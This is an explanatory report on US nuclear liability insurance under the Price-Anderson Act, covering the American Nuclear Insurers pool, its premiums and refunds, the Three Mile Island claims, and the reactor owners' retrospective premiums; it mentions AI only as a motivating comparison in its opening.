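# Nuclear Liability Insurance Under the Price-Anderson Act: The Insurers' Pool, Its Plant Inspections and the Lessons Drawn for AI

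## Why reactor accidents could not be insured in the ordinary way

The Price-Anderson Act is the United States law that determines who pays when an accident at a civilian nuclear plant injures people or damages property outside the plant. Congress passed it in 1957, when the first large private power reactors were still being designed or built, and has amended and extended it several times since. Each plant's operator buys liability insurance from a pool of insurance companies, today called American Nuclear Insurers. If the damage exceeds that cover, the owners of all the large reactors in the country share the next part of the cost. The industry owes nothing beyond a fixed total, and Congress decides what happens if the damage exceeds it. The pool's engineers also inspect the plants, as do inspectors from the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Some writers on artificial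 intelligence now treat the arrangement as a possible model, because the worst harms from AI might also cost more than any insurer or developer could pay.

By the standards of the insurance business this is a strange construction, and it makes sense only against the ordinary kind.

### What insurers normally rely on

Liability insurance pays the damages that a policyholder owes to other people. If an insurer covers 100,000 drivers, and one in twenty causes an accident each year at an average cost of $4,000, it should expect to pay $200 per driver, or $20 million in all. Nobody can tell which drivers will crash, but if the accidents are independent of one another, the number of claims will be close to 5,000, with a standard deviation of about 69, or 1.4 per cent. An insurer that charges each driver $250 can pay its claims and cover its running costs in almost any year. If its estimate is wrong,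 it can use the next year's claims to correct it.

Reactors met none of the usual conditions for insurance. Butler, who worked in the insurance business, noted in a 1959 actuarial paper, *Liability Insurance for the Nuclear Energy Hazard*, that most reactors then in private hands were small research machines, while several large power stations were still under construction. The only loss record came from government installations, and no member of the public had ever been injured by radiation or contamination from a major American one. That was reassuring but of little use to an underwriter, because a hundred reactor-years without a disaster rule out, at the usual 95 per cent confidence, only accident rates above about 3 in 100 a year. Ruling out a rate of one in 100,000 would take some 300,000 reactor-years without a disaster.

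Premiums also could not build up fast enough to cover a large loss. The larger of the two insurance pools formed in 1956 expected to collect less than $1 million in premiums in 1959, but it offered up to $46.5 million of cover on a single site. One full loss would have used up more than 46 years of premiums at that rate.

Butler's account points to two further difficulties. Radiation injuries such as leukaemia can appear slowly, so an insurer might not know for decades what an accident had cost. A single release could also lead to simultaneous claims on the liability policies of the operator, the reactor's designer, its parts suppliers and nearby businesses, and the same few insurers bore the risk on many of those policies. Insurers therefore began in 1958 to exclude most serious nuclear hazards from their regular liability policies and to cover them only through the pools. Butler conceded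 that insurers priced the risk largely by "flying by the seat of your pants".

*The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report to Congress prepared for the NRC, draws the same contrast with car insurance and concludes that actuarial assessment of the nuclear risk is still impossible. Its chapter on insurance relies largely on material from American Nuclear Insurers, which has an interest in the system, but the arithmetic supports this conclusion.

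Four terms from the insurance trade and from the economics of liability recur throughout the subject.

Capacity is the most that insurers together will cover on one risk. If ten companies will each cover a factory for up to $2 million, the capacity for that factory is $20 million, even if the owner would pay for more. Reinsurance is insurance that an insurer buys to pass on part of its own risk. An insurer that writes a $10 million policy but can bear only $4 million of the loss passes the other $6 million to a reinsurer, along with a share of the premium. About 30 per cent of the nuclear pools' early capacity came from reinsurers.

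Insurance can also make people less careful, which economists call moral hazard. A driver whose insurer pays for every dent, for example, has less reason to park with care. A company that cannot pay for all the harm it could cause is judgment-proof, and the threat of a lawsuit deters it too little. Suppose a utility with $200 million in assets runs a plant whose worst accident would cost $2 billion. A court can take only the $200 million, so the utility has no financial reason to consider the other $1.8 billion. Compulsory insurance is one remedy, since the insurer will charge for a risk that the company would otherwise ignore. But this works only up to the policy's limit, and it reintroduces moral hazard.

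### From government monopoly to the 1957 Act

Before 1954 there could be no private reactors to insure. As Green (1973) explains in *Nuclear Power*, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 barred private persons from owning fissionable material or the facilities that used it. The government owned both and bore the risks itself. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed companies to own and run reactors under licence from the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency with the awkward double duty of promoting the new industry and regulating it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) later took over the regulatory role.

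Francis McCune, who ran General Electric's atomic products division, raised the insurance problem while Congress was still working on the 1954 law. He told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that a major accident could do more damage than any contractor or insurance company had the assets to cover. He wanted industry to buy what private insurance it could and the government to provide some protection above that. The committee put the matter aside, since no private reactor would start up for years. If anything, the new law made things worse for industry by requiring licensees to hold the government harmless for damage from the nuclear material it leased to them.

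Insurers soon began receiving inquiries about policies of $50 million to $100 million. Butler recalled that a $5 million limit was "a big deal" at the time, and that the domestic and foreign markets together would probably have covered no more than $20 million for any one risk. According to Arceneaux and colleagues, the most that insurers had made available to any other American industry was $15 million.

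The Commission invited a group of insurance executives to study its records and visit its installations. They reported in June 1955 that the potential for catastrophe, though remote, was more serious than anything then known in industry. That autumn they thought they could offer about $25 million per plant. They reached $60 million, four times the previous record, by asking practically every eligible company in the country to take a small share of the risk and by drawing on reinsurers abroad.

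In 1955 Hudson Searing, president of Consolidated Edison in New York, said that the lack of insurance would not hold up his company's planned reactor, because the risk was still three or four years off. In March 1956 he told a closed seminar of the Joint Committee that the company would build the reactor but would not load the fuel until somebody solved the insurance problem. Other utilities said they would not even begin construction. Suppliers were worried too, because a firm like General Electric might own far more than the small utility that bought its equipment, which made it the obvious company to sue once the utility's money ran out.

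The companies that refused stood to gain from free or cheap government cover, and not everyone in Washington took their refusals at face value. An expert panel told the Joint Committee in January 1956 that a shortage of insurance could not delay anything for another two or three years, and called a federal programme a threat to private atomic enterprise. Representative Chet Holifield of California dissented from the bill as an uneconomic subsidy, although Johnson (1990), in *Nuclear Power and the Price-Anderson Act*, records that he became a defender of the law in the 1960s. Still, the gap in cover was real. The insurers had offered an unprecedented $60 million and said openly that they could not cover the full hazard. They objected to the government competing with them below that amount, but not to its providing cover above it.

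The Commission wanted no upper limit on what the government promised to pay, arguing that nobody could estimate the worst loss. Senator Clinton Anderson, the committee's chairman and a former insurance man, doubted that Congress would agree to an unlimited commitment. He adopted a limit of $500 million, which came from James Ramey, the committee's staff director. Ramey later described it to Johnson as a common-sense compromise between industry's wish for unlimited cover and the view of some in Congress that there should be none. The figure was not based on a study of accidents, and it stayed the same even as the available damage estimates rose. In June 1956 the Commission told the committee that a complete release from a reactor of 200,000 electrical kilowatts could do as much as $900 million of property damage.

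The fullest estimate of what a reactor accident could do came in March 1957, while Congress was considering the bill for a second year. It was the Atomic Energy Commission's *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, known as WASH-740 or the Brookhaven report, after the laboratory whose staff did most of the work. The report calculated the effects of the worst accidents at a typical power reactor of 500 thermal megawatts. Butler summarised the results as ranging from no deaths to 3,400 killed and 43,000 injured, and from about $500,000 to $7 billion in property damage. The losses depend on how much radioactive material escapes and where it goes.

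The report said much less about the odds of such an accident. Some of the experts thought the subject too vague to put into numbers. Others, who shared the doubt, suggested a chance of between one in 100,000 and one in a billion per reactor per year. With $7 billion in property damage, the expected loss per reactor would be anywhere from $7 to $70,000 a year, a range too wide for an underwriter to set a price. But a power company could easily have paid even $70,000, so the main obstacle was that no insurer had $7 billion to cover a claim.

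The Commission re-examined the report in 1964 and 1965, and its worst-case estimates did not fall. Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* gives the revised figures as 45,000 deaths and $17 billion in property damage. At the time, the Commission told Congress only that the damage "would not be less" and might be substantially more. Johnson's notes show that it released the working papers in 1973, after outside requests.

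The Price-Anderson Act became law on 2 September 1957. It was meant to ensure that money would be available for the public's claims after a catastrophe, and to remove the threat of enormous claims that was keeping private companies out of the nuclear industry. The operator of a large power reactor, with a capacity of at least 100,000 electrical kilowatts, had to carry all the liability insurance that private insurers would sell, which was $60 million at the time. The government promised to pay up to another $500 million for each accident, an arrangement known as government indemnity. Everyone's liability was capped at the combined $560 million, and if claims exceeded that, a court would divide the money among the victims.

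The operator's cover also protected anyone else who might be liable, such as the designer, a parts supplier or, in the insurers' favourite example, the owner of an aeroplane that crashed into the reactor. This arrangement, called channelling, met the suppliers' main objection because injured people could claim on the operator's insurance whoever had caused the accident. The limit on liability fully met the Act's aim of encouraging the nuclear industry but only partly met its aim of protecting the public, since $560 million was 8 per cent of the worst property damage in an estimate the government had published six months earlier.

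### The amendments and today's layers

Congress gave the Act an expiry date and has repeatedly postponed it. The date matters only for new reactors, since a plant that already has the protection keeps it for as long as it operates. Congress made most of the substantive changes to the Act when extending it. The table's entries up to 2005 come from Arceneaux and colleagues, and the last comes from the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

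| Year | Main change |
|---|---|
| 1966 | After an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", an officially declared severe release, defendants must waive most legal defences, so victims need not prove fault |
| 1975 | Creates a second layer, up to $5 million from each large reactor after an accident; extends the Act to 1987 |
| 1988 | Raises that payment to $63 million per reactor, at no more than $10 million a year; extends the Act to 2002 |
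| 2005 | Raises it to $95.8 million, at no more than $15 million a year, with the yearly cap now rising with inflation; extends the Act to 2025 |
| 2024 | Extends the Act to the end of 2065 |

The 1975 change altered the system most, by replacing the government's money with the reactor owners' own. By late 1982, federal indemnity for large reactors had effectively ended.

Price-Anderson coverage has two layers, described here using the Congressional Research Service's figures as of February 2025. The primary layer is $500 million of private liability insurance for each large plant site. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all 95 large reactors must contribute up to $165.9 million per reactor, including a 5 per cent surcharge. They pay into this secondary layer only after an accident, and the basic payments are spread over several years, at no more than $24.7 million per reactor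 a year. The two layers together provide about $16.3 billion for a single accident, which is also the most the industry can owe. Any payment beyond that would need the approval of Congress, and the Act does not specify where the money would come from.

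## How the insurers' pool gathers capacity, sets premiums and pays claims

The operators of large American power reactors buy all $500 million of the primary layer from one seller, American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), an association in Glastonbury, Connecticut. ANI issues the policies, collects the premiums and handles the claims, while its member companies carry the risk through a pool.

In a pool, a group of insurers agree to cover the same set of risks, and each takes a fixed percentage of every premium and every loss. An ordinary insurance company backs its policies with its own assets alone. A mutual belongs to its policyholders, who keep the gains and bear the losses. Nuclear power companies also own a mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which covers damage to the plants themselves. A government fund draws on taxes or compulsory fees, and taxpayers usually make up any shortfall.

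The main attraction of a pool is that its members mostly insure other things. A company that insures millions of homes and cars can absorb a nuclear loss that would badly hurt an insurer that covers only reactors. AM Best, which rates insurers' finances, counts NEIL's reliance on a single market among the reasons its results can be volatile.

ANI is a voluntary, unincorporated association whose members' obligations are "several and not joint", so each member owes only its own share of a loss. The Connecticut Insurance Department's *Order Adopting Report of Examination*, a review of ANI's finances as of November 2020, lists each member's share. Everest Reinsurance had one of the largest, at 12.9 per cent, and Evanston Insurance had the smallest, at 0.43 per cent. The policy limit was then $450 million, so a full loss at one site would have cost Everest about $58 million and Evanston about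 $1.9 million before reinsurance. If Everest had gone bankrupt, no other member would have had to cover its $58 million. For this reason, ANI admits only companies that meet its tests of financial strength.

ANI lists on its policies only the members licensed in every state. The other members reinsure them, so losses still spread across the whole membership.

### From 246 companies to 22

Insurers formed three nuclear pools in 1956. The stock companies, which belong to shareholders, formed one for liability and one for property damage, and the mutual companies formed a single pool for both. By 1959, according to Butler, 141 stock companies had pooled $46.5 million of liability capacity and 105 mutuals had added $13.5 million. The two groups reinsured each other, so the stock companies bore 77.5 per cent of any loss and the mutuals 22.5 per cent, whichever group had issued the policy. A stock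 company could join by committing as little as $25,000 per risk. Both groups kept slightly more capacity than they offered, so they would not have to cut customers' limits when a member left.

Members had to give up the right to insure nuclear facilities on their own account. Butler explained that American liability insurers had an "ancient and unhappy history" of pools that members could use when they liked. Members used those pools for the risks they did not want to carry themselves, and the pools lost money. Exclusive membership solved that problem, but it also left operators with almost no choice of insurer, because the stock and mutual pools used the same policy forms and charged the same rates.

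The two stock pools merged in December 1974, and the combined pool took the name American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) in March 1978. The mutual pool was still separate during the Three Mile Island accident a year later. ANI is now the only pool selling nuclear liability insurance in the United States, and its members include large mutuals such as State Farm and Liberty Mutual.

The number of insurers in the liability programme fell from 47 in 1998, when the pool had 58 members in all, to 23 in 2019, according to Arceneaux and colleagues. The Connecticut examiners found 22 in late 2020. Some members disappeared through mergers. Others had joined only for the property business and left after ANI stopped insuring plants directly against damage in the late 1990s. Several withdrew after the 11 September 2001 attacks because ANI's policies cover terrorism, and one left after the 2011 Fukushima accident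 in Japan, although it cost the pool nothing. Three companies joined in 2017.

The companies that remain have taken on much more of the risk. In 1998, ANI's members kept 31.1 per cent of each policy, or about $62 million of a $200 million limit, and passed the rest to reinsurers. By 2019, they were keeping 66 per cent, or $297 million of a $450 million limit. In its *Position Statement #54* of June 2024, the American Nuclear Society, the professional body for nuclear engineers and scientists, still put the members' share at about two thirds.

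Much of the remaining third goes to NEIL, the power companies' own mutual insurer, so the industry itself carries part of what the law treats as private insurance. NEIL took 45 per cent of the liability risk from 1999 to 2002, or $90 million per site. When ANI raised its limit by half in 2003, NEIL offered roughly the same dollar amount as before, so its share fell. By 2019 NEIL had 27.1 per cent, about $122 million, and reinsurers elsewhere in the world had only 6.9 per cent.

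ANI also reinsures NEIL, and in 2020 it took on $116 million of the property cover that NEIL sells to the plants. An accident severe enough to use up a site's liability policy would very probably wreck the reactor too, so any ANI member that had joined the property programme would pay on both policies. The early pools tried hard to avoid such double exposure.

### What the policy covers

The Facility Form, the policy an operator buys to satisfy the Act, covers one site. It pays for injury and property damage to the public caused by nuclear material that escapes from the plant or from a shipment to or from it. It protects anyone who may be liable, except the federal government. The cover runs continuously, including while the owner dismantles the plant, until somebody cancels it or the money runs out. Claimants normally have until ten years after cancellation to come forward, and some claims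 ANI received in the 2010s concerned exposures in the 1960s.

The policy does not pay for damage to the plant itself or for claims under workers' compensation laws. It pays to clean up contaminated land outside the site only after a transport accident or an officially declared severe release. Since 1994, it has also reimbursed states and towns for the extra cost of feeding, housing, transporting and policing people during an evacuation.

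Injured workers can also sue companies other than their own employer; a contractor's employee might sue the plant operator, for example. In 1988, insurers and operators moved these claims to a separate policy so that they would not use up money meant for the public. According to American Nuclear Insurers' *Insurance*, the whole industry shares a single $500 million limit under this worker policy, whereas each site has its own $500 million limit under the Facility Form.

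ANI still has few customers. At the start of 2019 it insured 58 sites with operating power reactors, 59 other nuclear facilities (such as university reactors, fuel plants and closed sites), and 166 suppliers and transporters.

### A limit that has lost ground to inflation

The limit rose from $60 million in 1957 to $500 million in January 2024, but consumer prices rose faster. The table's limits up to 2017, and their values in 2019 dollars, come from Arceneaux and colleagues. The last column, calculated from their figures, shows how much inflation had eroded each limit by the time the insurers raised it. The 2024 value adjusts for a rise of about 21 per cent in consumer prices since 2019.

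| Limit in force from | Limit ($ million) | Value in 2019 dollars ($ million) | Value just before the next rise, in 2019 dollars ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 60 | 546 | 474 |
| 1966 | 74 | 584 | 515 |
| 1969 | 82 | 571 | 501 |
| 1972 | 95 | 581 | 492 |
| 1974 | 110 | 570 | 523 |
| 1975 | 125 | 594 | 528 |
| 1977 | 140 | 591 | 493 |
| 1979 | 160 | 563 | 346 |
| 1988 | 200 | 432 | 278 |
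| 2003 | 300 | 417 | 352 |
| 2010 | 375 | 440 | 375 |
| 2017 | 450 | 450 | about 373 |
| 2024 | 500 | about 415 | – |

In real terms, the cover is about a quarter smaller than in 1957. Until 1979, the insurers raised the limit every few years, roughly in line with inflation. They then left it at $160 million for nine years and at $200 million for another fifteen. By 2003, the cover was worth about half as much in real terms as in 1957.

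The law does not prevent this, since it sets no target and requires only as much cover as private insurers will sell on reasonable terms. The reactor owners' payments into the secondary layer rise with inflation every five years, but the primary limit rises only when ANI's members and reinsurers agree to put up more. Each decides separately how much it could stand to lose in one accident, and ANI does not always know its reasons. Reinsurers have not always followed the members. When the limit rose from $375 million to $450 million in 2017, the members took on the entire increase.

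The government has also put little pressure on the pool to raise the primary limit. The size of the primary layer has mattered much less to total cover since the secondary layer was created. The primary layer is now $500 million, about 3 per cent of the $16.3 billion available for a single accident. The NRC told Congress in 2021 that increases in the primary limit added only marginally to total cover, and that Congress did not need to act on the limit.

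### How ANI sets the premium

Because there have been so few losses to base premiums on, ANI's underwriters compare plants with one another. They consider the reactor's type, use and thermal power, the people and property nearby, the containment building, and the plant's operating record. Size and location usually matter most, so a large reactor near a city costs more to insure than a small one in the countryside. Underwriters also look at earthquake risk and weather. ANI applies a discount or surcharge based on operating history, which it now scores through its Engineering Rating Factor. This method can rank plants sensibly, but it cannot show whether premiums as a whole are too high or too low.

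In 2019, the average annual premium for the full $450 million was $987,000 at a site with one reactor, $1.5 million at a site with two and $1.9 million at a site with three. Additional reactors cost less to insure because all the reactors on a site share one limit. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the 2025 average at about $1.1 million for a one-reactor site and $1.5 million across all sites. One-reactor sites paid an average of about $2.20 per $1,000 of cover in both years, so their premiums rose only in line with the limit.

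These prices are before refunds, which are large. The Industry Credit Rating Plan, which dates from the start of the pools, lets ANI set premiums cautiously and refund money if the feared losses do not occur. ANI puts about 75 per cent of each premium into a reserve fund that it can use only for claims and the cost of handling them. The other 25 per cent pays for administration, engineers, state taxes, brokers' commissions and profit. After ten years, ANI refunds as much as it can, given the industry's claims experience.

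If an operator pays a premium of $1 million, about $750,000 goes into the reserve. In July 2018, ANI refunded about 92 per cent of the amount reserved from 2008 premiums. At that rate, the operator gets back $690,000 after ten years, and the insurance appears to have cost $310,000.

The true cost is higher, because the insurers keep the investment income on the fund. At 3 per cent interest, $750,000 would earn about $258,000 over the ten years. At the same rate, a refund of $690,000 after ten years is worth only about $513,000 on the day the operator pays the premium, so the policy really costs about $487,000. Arceneaux and colleagues report that investment income provides around half of what members and reinsurers earn from the business.

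Some refunds have been smaller, with ANI returning $161,000 of every $1 million that operators and other policyholders paid in 1989. For premiums paid from 1957 to 2008, it returned $782 million, about 62 per cent of the reserved money. The refund depends on claims across the industry, so a lawsuit against one plant reduces what all the others get back.

According to Connecticut Insurance Department figures, ANI's fund for future refunds held about $726 million at the end of November 2020, including the portion for its reinsurers' share of the business. That was more than the $450 million limit on any one site. If ANI had charged a full loss to the fund, as the plan allows, it could have paid the claims without asking its members for more capital. Power companies would have borne much of the loss by going without refunds they were expecting.

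Policyholders have now in effect prepaid much of a first large loss, but they had not done so in the early decades. By the end of 1978, they had paid only about $92 million into the reserve since the pools began, before any refunds or claims, while the limit stood at $140 million. A full loss then would have cost the insurers some of their own money. Today the insurers provide real protection against a second large loss, or against a first one that comes after the fund has run down.

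The business pays its members steadily. In the year to November 2020, ANI paid them $40.6 million from all its programmes, including foreign ones, and its charge for losses was slightly negative because it released some old reserves.

### Three Mile Island

The pools' only large accident began on 28 March 1979, when equipment failures and operators' mistakes caused part of the second reactor's core to melt at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. Very little radioactivity escaped, and investigators detected no effect on anyone's health. The accident still frightened people for miles around, and the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children near the plant to leave.

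The insurers' representatives had already reached Harrisburg the day after the accident. They opened a claims office on 31 March, within 24 hours of the governor's advice, and advertised in local newspapers. They advanced families cash for food, lodging and travel. According to the American Nuclear Society, the office paid out almost $12,000 on its first day and had helped 2,400 people by 2 April. On its busiest day, 9 April, it paid $167,286.

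About $1.2 million went to 3,170 evacuation claimants, an average of less than $400 each, and another $92,000 went to 636 people for lost wages. Adjusters asked families to return whatever they did not spend, and the NRC reports that families returned several thousand dollars.

The lawsuits took much longer and cost far more. In September 1981, the pools settled a combined suit by paying $20 million for economic losses within 25 miles of the plant and $5 million for a public health fund. Litigation over personal injuries continued until 2003. In all, the pools spent about $71 million on the accident, of which $42 million went to claimants and $29 million to legal and other expenses. The liability policy did not cover the plant's cleanup, which cost roughly $973 million, because that was damage to the owner's property.

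Three Mile Island had $140 million of liability cover on the day of the accident, as an NRC document from the period shows. Arceneaux and colleagues give that figure in one passage but $160 million in another. The limit rose to $160 million at other plants on 1 May 1979. Some later histories seem to suggest that the accident prompted this increase, but the pools had told the NRC about it in January, two months before the accident. On 1 May, the pools said that because of the accident they were unwilling to offer the new limit at Three Mile Island, although the owner had asked for it (NRC, 1979).

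The pools therefore spent about half of the available cover. The power companies did not have to contribute to the secondary layer, and they have not had to since.

ANI still runs the emergency service and takes part in the industry's yearly drills. Its members once had to supply the claims staff, but it now hires an outside firm that specialises in large industrial accidents. In a leaflet for people who live near plants, American Nuclear Insurers (2019) assures them that they do not need a lawyer to collect emergency money or claim damages.

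### Six decades of claims

Three Mile Island accounts for a small part of what the pools have spent. From 1957 to the end of 2018, they handled 243 alleged incidents under all their nuclear liability policies and paid about $522 million. About $371 million of this, or 71%, went to lawyers, experts and other expenses of investigating and fighting claims, and about $151 million went to claimants.

Ten class actions, in which a few people sue on behalf of a large group, cost $291 million to handle, more than three quarters of all the expenses. Lawsuits over radiation were rare before 1979, but they multiplied after the publicity around Three Mile Island and after a jury awarded punitive damages to the estate of Karen Silkwood, a worker at a Kerr-McGee plutonium plant. Most claims since then have concerned workers' exposures or the small releases that regulators permit in normal operation, and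 the claimants have had to show that such doses made them ill or damaged their property.

Two cases account for most of the compensation. One is Three Mile Island, and in the other, the nuclear company Babcock & Wilcox and a fellow policyholder settled with hundreds of claimants against ANI's wishes. Excluding the compensation in both cases, the pools spent nearly $15 on expenses for every dollar they paid to claimants. Those ratios imply that the Babcock & Wilcox settlement cost around $80 million.

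ANI's explanation is that most of the big lawsuits had no merit, and that courts eventually found this after expensive litigation. For example, about a hundred more people sued after the Babcock & Wilcox settlement and lost. ANI says on its website that it retains "top experts in relevant disciplines of radiation science" to contest such claims, and it takes credit there for helping to develop the case law. Its explanation has some truth to it, because a low dose of radiation rarely leaves any trace linking it to a particular cancer, which makes weak claims easy to bring.

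But the same difficulty also defeats people whose illness really did come from a plant, and a ratio of costs to compensation cannot distinguish them from people whose illness did not. ANI supplied both the figures and the commentary. The policyholders in the Babcock & Wilcox case evidently thought that paying was wiser than fighting on. Legal bills also affect the public because they count against the policy limit, so ANI's spending on defence reduces the money available to victims under that policy unless ANI chooses to restore the limit.

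### How stable the cover has been

Insurers and the NRC present the pool as unusually stable. They point out that nuclear operators could still buy cover in the mid-1980s, when many American businesses could hardly find liability insurance at any price, and again after the attacks of 2001 and during the financial crisis of 2008. The claim is true as far as availability goes, since no operator of a large reactor seems to have gone without a policy.

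Prices and terms were less steady. The pools left the limit at $160 million throughout the liability crisis of the 1980s while inflation reduced its value. Total premiums more than doubled, from $35.5 million in 1984 to $73.5 million in 1988. New reactors and the 25% rise in the limit in 1988 hardly account for all of that increase.

After September 2001, ANI replaced each site's separate terrorism cover with one limit shared across the industry. It restored the separate limits after Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in 2002, under which the federal government reinsures such losses. Insurers cite the increase in cover from $200 million to $300 million as proof of their commitment, but it came in 2003, once that support was in place. Premiums doubled between 2001 and 2003, from $35.1 million to $71.8 million, while cover rose by 50 per cent.

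The financial crisis is better evidence for the insurers' case. Premiums barely changed between 2008 and 2009. In 2010 ANI raised the limit by 25 per cent, and premiums rose only 19 per cent.

Insurers can be steady more easily when they know the most they can lose. The Facility Form's limit applies to the whole life of the policy, not to each accident. Every payment reduces the remaining limit, and ANI can choose whether to restore it, though so far it has generally agreed to. Exclusions in ordinary policies also keep the same insurers from having to pay for a nuclear loss under those policies. In 2019, the members' share of a full loss at one site would have been $297 million, or about 0.1 per cent of their combined surplus (the amount by which an insurer's assets exceed its debts) of more than $300 billion.

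Policy limits cannot be the whole explanation, because the businesses that lost their cover in the 1980s had them too. Nuclear insurers also had few large claims, customers legally required to buy cover, and a reserve fund to draw on before their own capital. These arrangements have never been tested by a full loss. The closest they came was Three Mile Island, where the pools paid promptly and then refused the site the extra $20 million of cover they were offering everyone else.

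## The second layer, paid by every reactor owner after an accident

A retrospective premium is a premium that is due only after a loss. Under the Price-Anderson Act, every owner of a large reactor must pay one if an accident at any plant in the country costs more than the $500 million covered by the primary layer. As of June 2024, no owner had ever had to pay one, according to the American Nuclear Society.

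An operator pays an ordinary premium every year, whether or not there is an accident, and the insurer bears the loss. With a retrospective premium, the owners bear the loss themselves, so the second layer is a promise among them to share costs.

The layer holds no money, although the NRC describes it as containing about $15 billion. A standing fund of that size would require owners to set aside about $158 million per reactor for an accident that will probably never happen. Without one, owners can use the money for other things, but victims have to rely on the owners being able to pay after an accident.

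The premium also differs from a tax, because ANI would collect it under an insurance policy and use it only to pay for the accident that triggered it, whereas tax money goes into the government's budget. An owner may not care much about the distinction, since it must join the plan to keep its operating licence.

### From $5 million to $158 million per reactor

The second layer, which Congress created in 1975, at first gave victims no extra money. Congress left the limit on liability at $560 million and reduced the government's share by whatever the owners promised. The government's share reached zero in November 1982, when the NRC licensed the 80th large reactor. By then the owners had promised $5 million for each reactor, or $400 million, and the primary layer provided the other $160 million. After that, each new reactor added $5 million to the total.

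In 1988, Congress raised the maximum from $5 million to $63 million per reactor. Arceneaux and colleagues describe the new figure as a compromise between compensating victims and not overburdening the industry. Congress also required the NRC to adjust the maximum for inflation at least every five years. Each new maximum since then has been worth between about $125 million and $136 million in 2019 dollars.

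The NRC set the amounts in 2023, and they were unchanged in August 2026 in eCFR's *Title 10*, the government's online edition of the NRC's rules. An owner owes at most $158.026 million per reactor for each accident, with no more than $24.714 million due in any one year. If claims and legal costs exceed both layers, a surcharge of up to 5 per cent can raise the maximum to $165.9 million. The next adjustment is due by 2028.

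The latest NRC count, from July 2025, has 95 reactors in the plan. Of these, 94 were operating, and the other was San Onofre Unit 1 in California, which closed decades ago but still takes part. The maximum for one accident is therefore:

$500 million + (95 × $165.9 million) = about $16.3 billion

Without the surcharge, the total is about $15.5 billion. Each reactor that joins or leaves the plan changes the maximum by about $166 million.

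### What a $10 billion accident would cost the owners

Suppose an accident causes $10 billion of damage to the public. ANI's policy for the site pays the first $500 million, which leaves $9.5 billion for the second layer. Reactor owners would owe $100 million for each of the 95 reactors. The yearly ceiling spreads this over five years, with four payments of $24.7 million and a last one of about $1.1 million.

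An owner of 20 reactors would owe $2 billion in total, with about $494 million due in each of the first four years. The company whose plant had the accident would owe the same $100 million per reactor as every other owner, including for the reactor it had lost.

| Damage to the public | Paid by the second layer | Per reactor | Owner of 20 reactors | Yearly payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | $1.5 billion | $15.8 million | $316 million | 1 |
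| $10 billion | $9.5 billion | $100 million | $2 billion | 5 |
| $16.3 billion or more | $15.8 billion | $165.9 million | $3.3 billion | 7 |

These ceilings apply separately to each accident. The Congressional Research Service calculates that a disaster like Fukushima, with releases from three reactors at one site, would have a liability limit of $47.8 billion, because it counts each reactor as a separate incident. On that reading, owners would owe up to $498 million for each reactor they have in the country, at up to $74 million per reactor a year.

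### Paying victims before the premiums arrive

The yearly ceiling protects the owners but delays compensation to victims. The owners of all 95 reactors would together pay at most about $2.3 billion a year. In the $10 billion example, the primary layer and the first year's premiums would provide about $2.8 billion, and victims could wait years for the other $7.2 billion.

The Act provides ways to close this gap, set out in OpenJurist's *42 U.S.C. § 2210*, an online copy of the statute. The NRC can ask Congress to appropriate the money, or it can borrow from the Treasury to the extent Congress has approved in an appropriation act. The owners then repay the advance with interest through their premiums. ANI can also call for premiums before the primary layer runs out, as soon as the liability "appears likely to exceed" it.

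Either kind of advance needs a vote in Congress. The insurers handed out cash within days of the Three Mile Island accident, but only the primary layer can be relied on to pay that fast. If a court finds that claims may exceed both layers, no more than 15 per cent of their combined total, or about $2.4 billion, can be paid out without its consent.

The delay also reduces the value of the owners' promise to pay. At 4 per cent interest, the maximum of $15.8 billion, paid in seven year-end instalments, would be worth about $13.6 billion on the day of the accident. For a loss that large, the government could pay victims early only by using part of the premiums for interest or by adding money of its own.

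### If an owner does not pay

ANI covers the first defaults, but only up to $30 million after one accident or $60 million after more than one. A bonding agreement entitles it to recover this money with interest, so its commitment is closer to a short-term loan than to insurance. Thirty million dollars would cover one reactor's payment for a year, with about $5 million left over. If the owner of 20 reactors defaulted in the $10 billion example, $494 million would go unpaid in the first year alone.

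The other owners would not have to cover a defaulting owner's share, because the Act limits each owner to its own proportional share of the claims. Every owner signs an agreement under which the NRC pays any premium the owner fails to pay and then recovers the money from it. The NRC would probably have to ask Congress for the funds. Taxpayers would bear the loss until the defaulting owner repaid it.

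The NRC's rules give it strong powers to recover money it has paid on an owner's behalf. It gets a claim, called a lien, on all of the owner's property. If it decides that the owner can afford to repay and the owner has not done so after 120 days, it can begin by suspending the operating licence for 30 days and can eventually end it. These powers would work much better against an owner that is unwilling to pay than against one that has run out of money, since a plant without a licence earns nothing and other creditors will also want to be paid.

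To reduce this risk, the NRC requires every owner to show each year that it could pay. An owner can use a bond, a bank's letter of credit or government securities held in escrow. Most owners instead submit a certified financial statement showing that their cash flow could cover the payment within three months. This costs them little, but it sets no money aside.

Some owners of nuclear plants have gone bankrupt. FirstEnergy Solutions, the power-generating subsidiary of FirstEnergy, filed for bankruptcy in March 2018, and Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) filed in January 2019. No retrospective premiums were due during either bankruptcy, so nobody knows how a bankruptcy court would treat them.

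### Whether the owners could afford the payments

The NRC has studied whether reactor owners could afford these payments since 1976, when Professor Ronald Melicher of the University of Colorado used the accounts of four utilities to calculate how a payment of $3 million or $5 million per reactor would have affected them. He concluded that all four could have paid without undue strain. The NRC repeated the analysis with larger amounts in 1979, 1983 and 1998.

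Arceneaux and colleagues updated it in 2020, using the 2018 accounts of eight owners that held the equivalent of about 47 reactors, half the national fleet. They subtracted payments of between $5 million and $150 million per reactor from each company's earnings, then looked at its cash flow, earnings per share, return on shareholders' equity and interest coverage. They calculated interest coverage as net income plus the interest bill, divided by the interest bill, and treated a result below 2 as a sign of hardship.

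The burden grows with the size of the fleet. Exelon, which owned the equivalent of 17.35 reactors, would have owed $347 million for the year at $20 million per reactor. Its earnings per share would have fallen by 12 per cent and its interest coverage from 2.36 to 2.15. At $50 million per reactor, its earnings per share would have fallen by 37 per cent and its coverage to 1.83. Xcel, with three reactors, would have lost 10 per cent of its earnings per share at the $50 million level.

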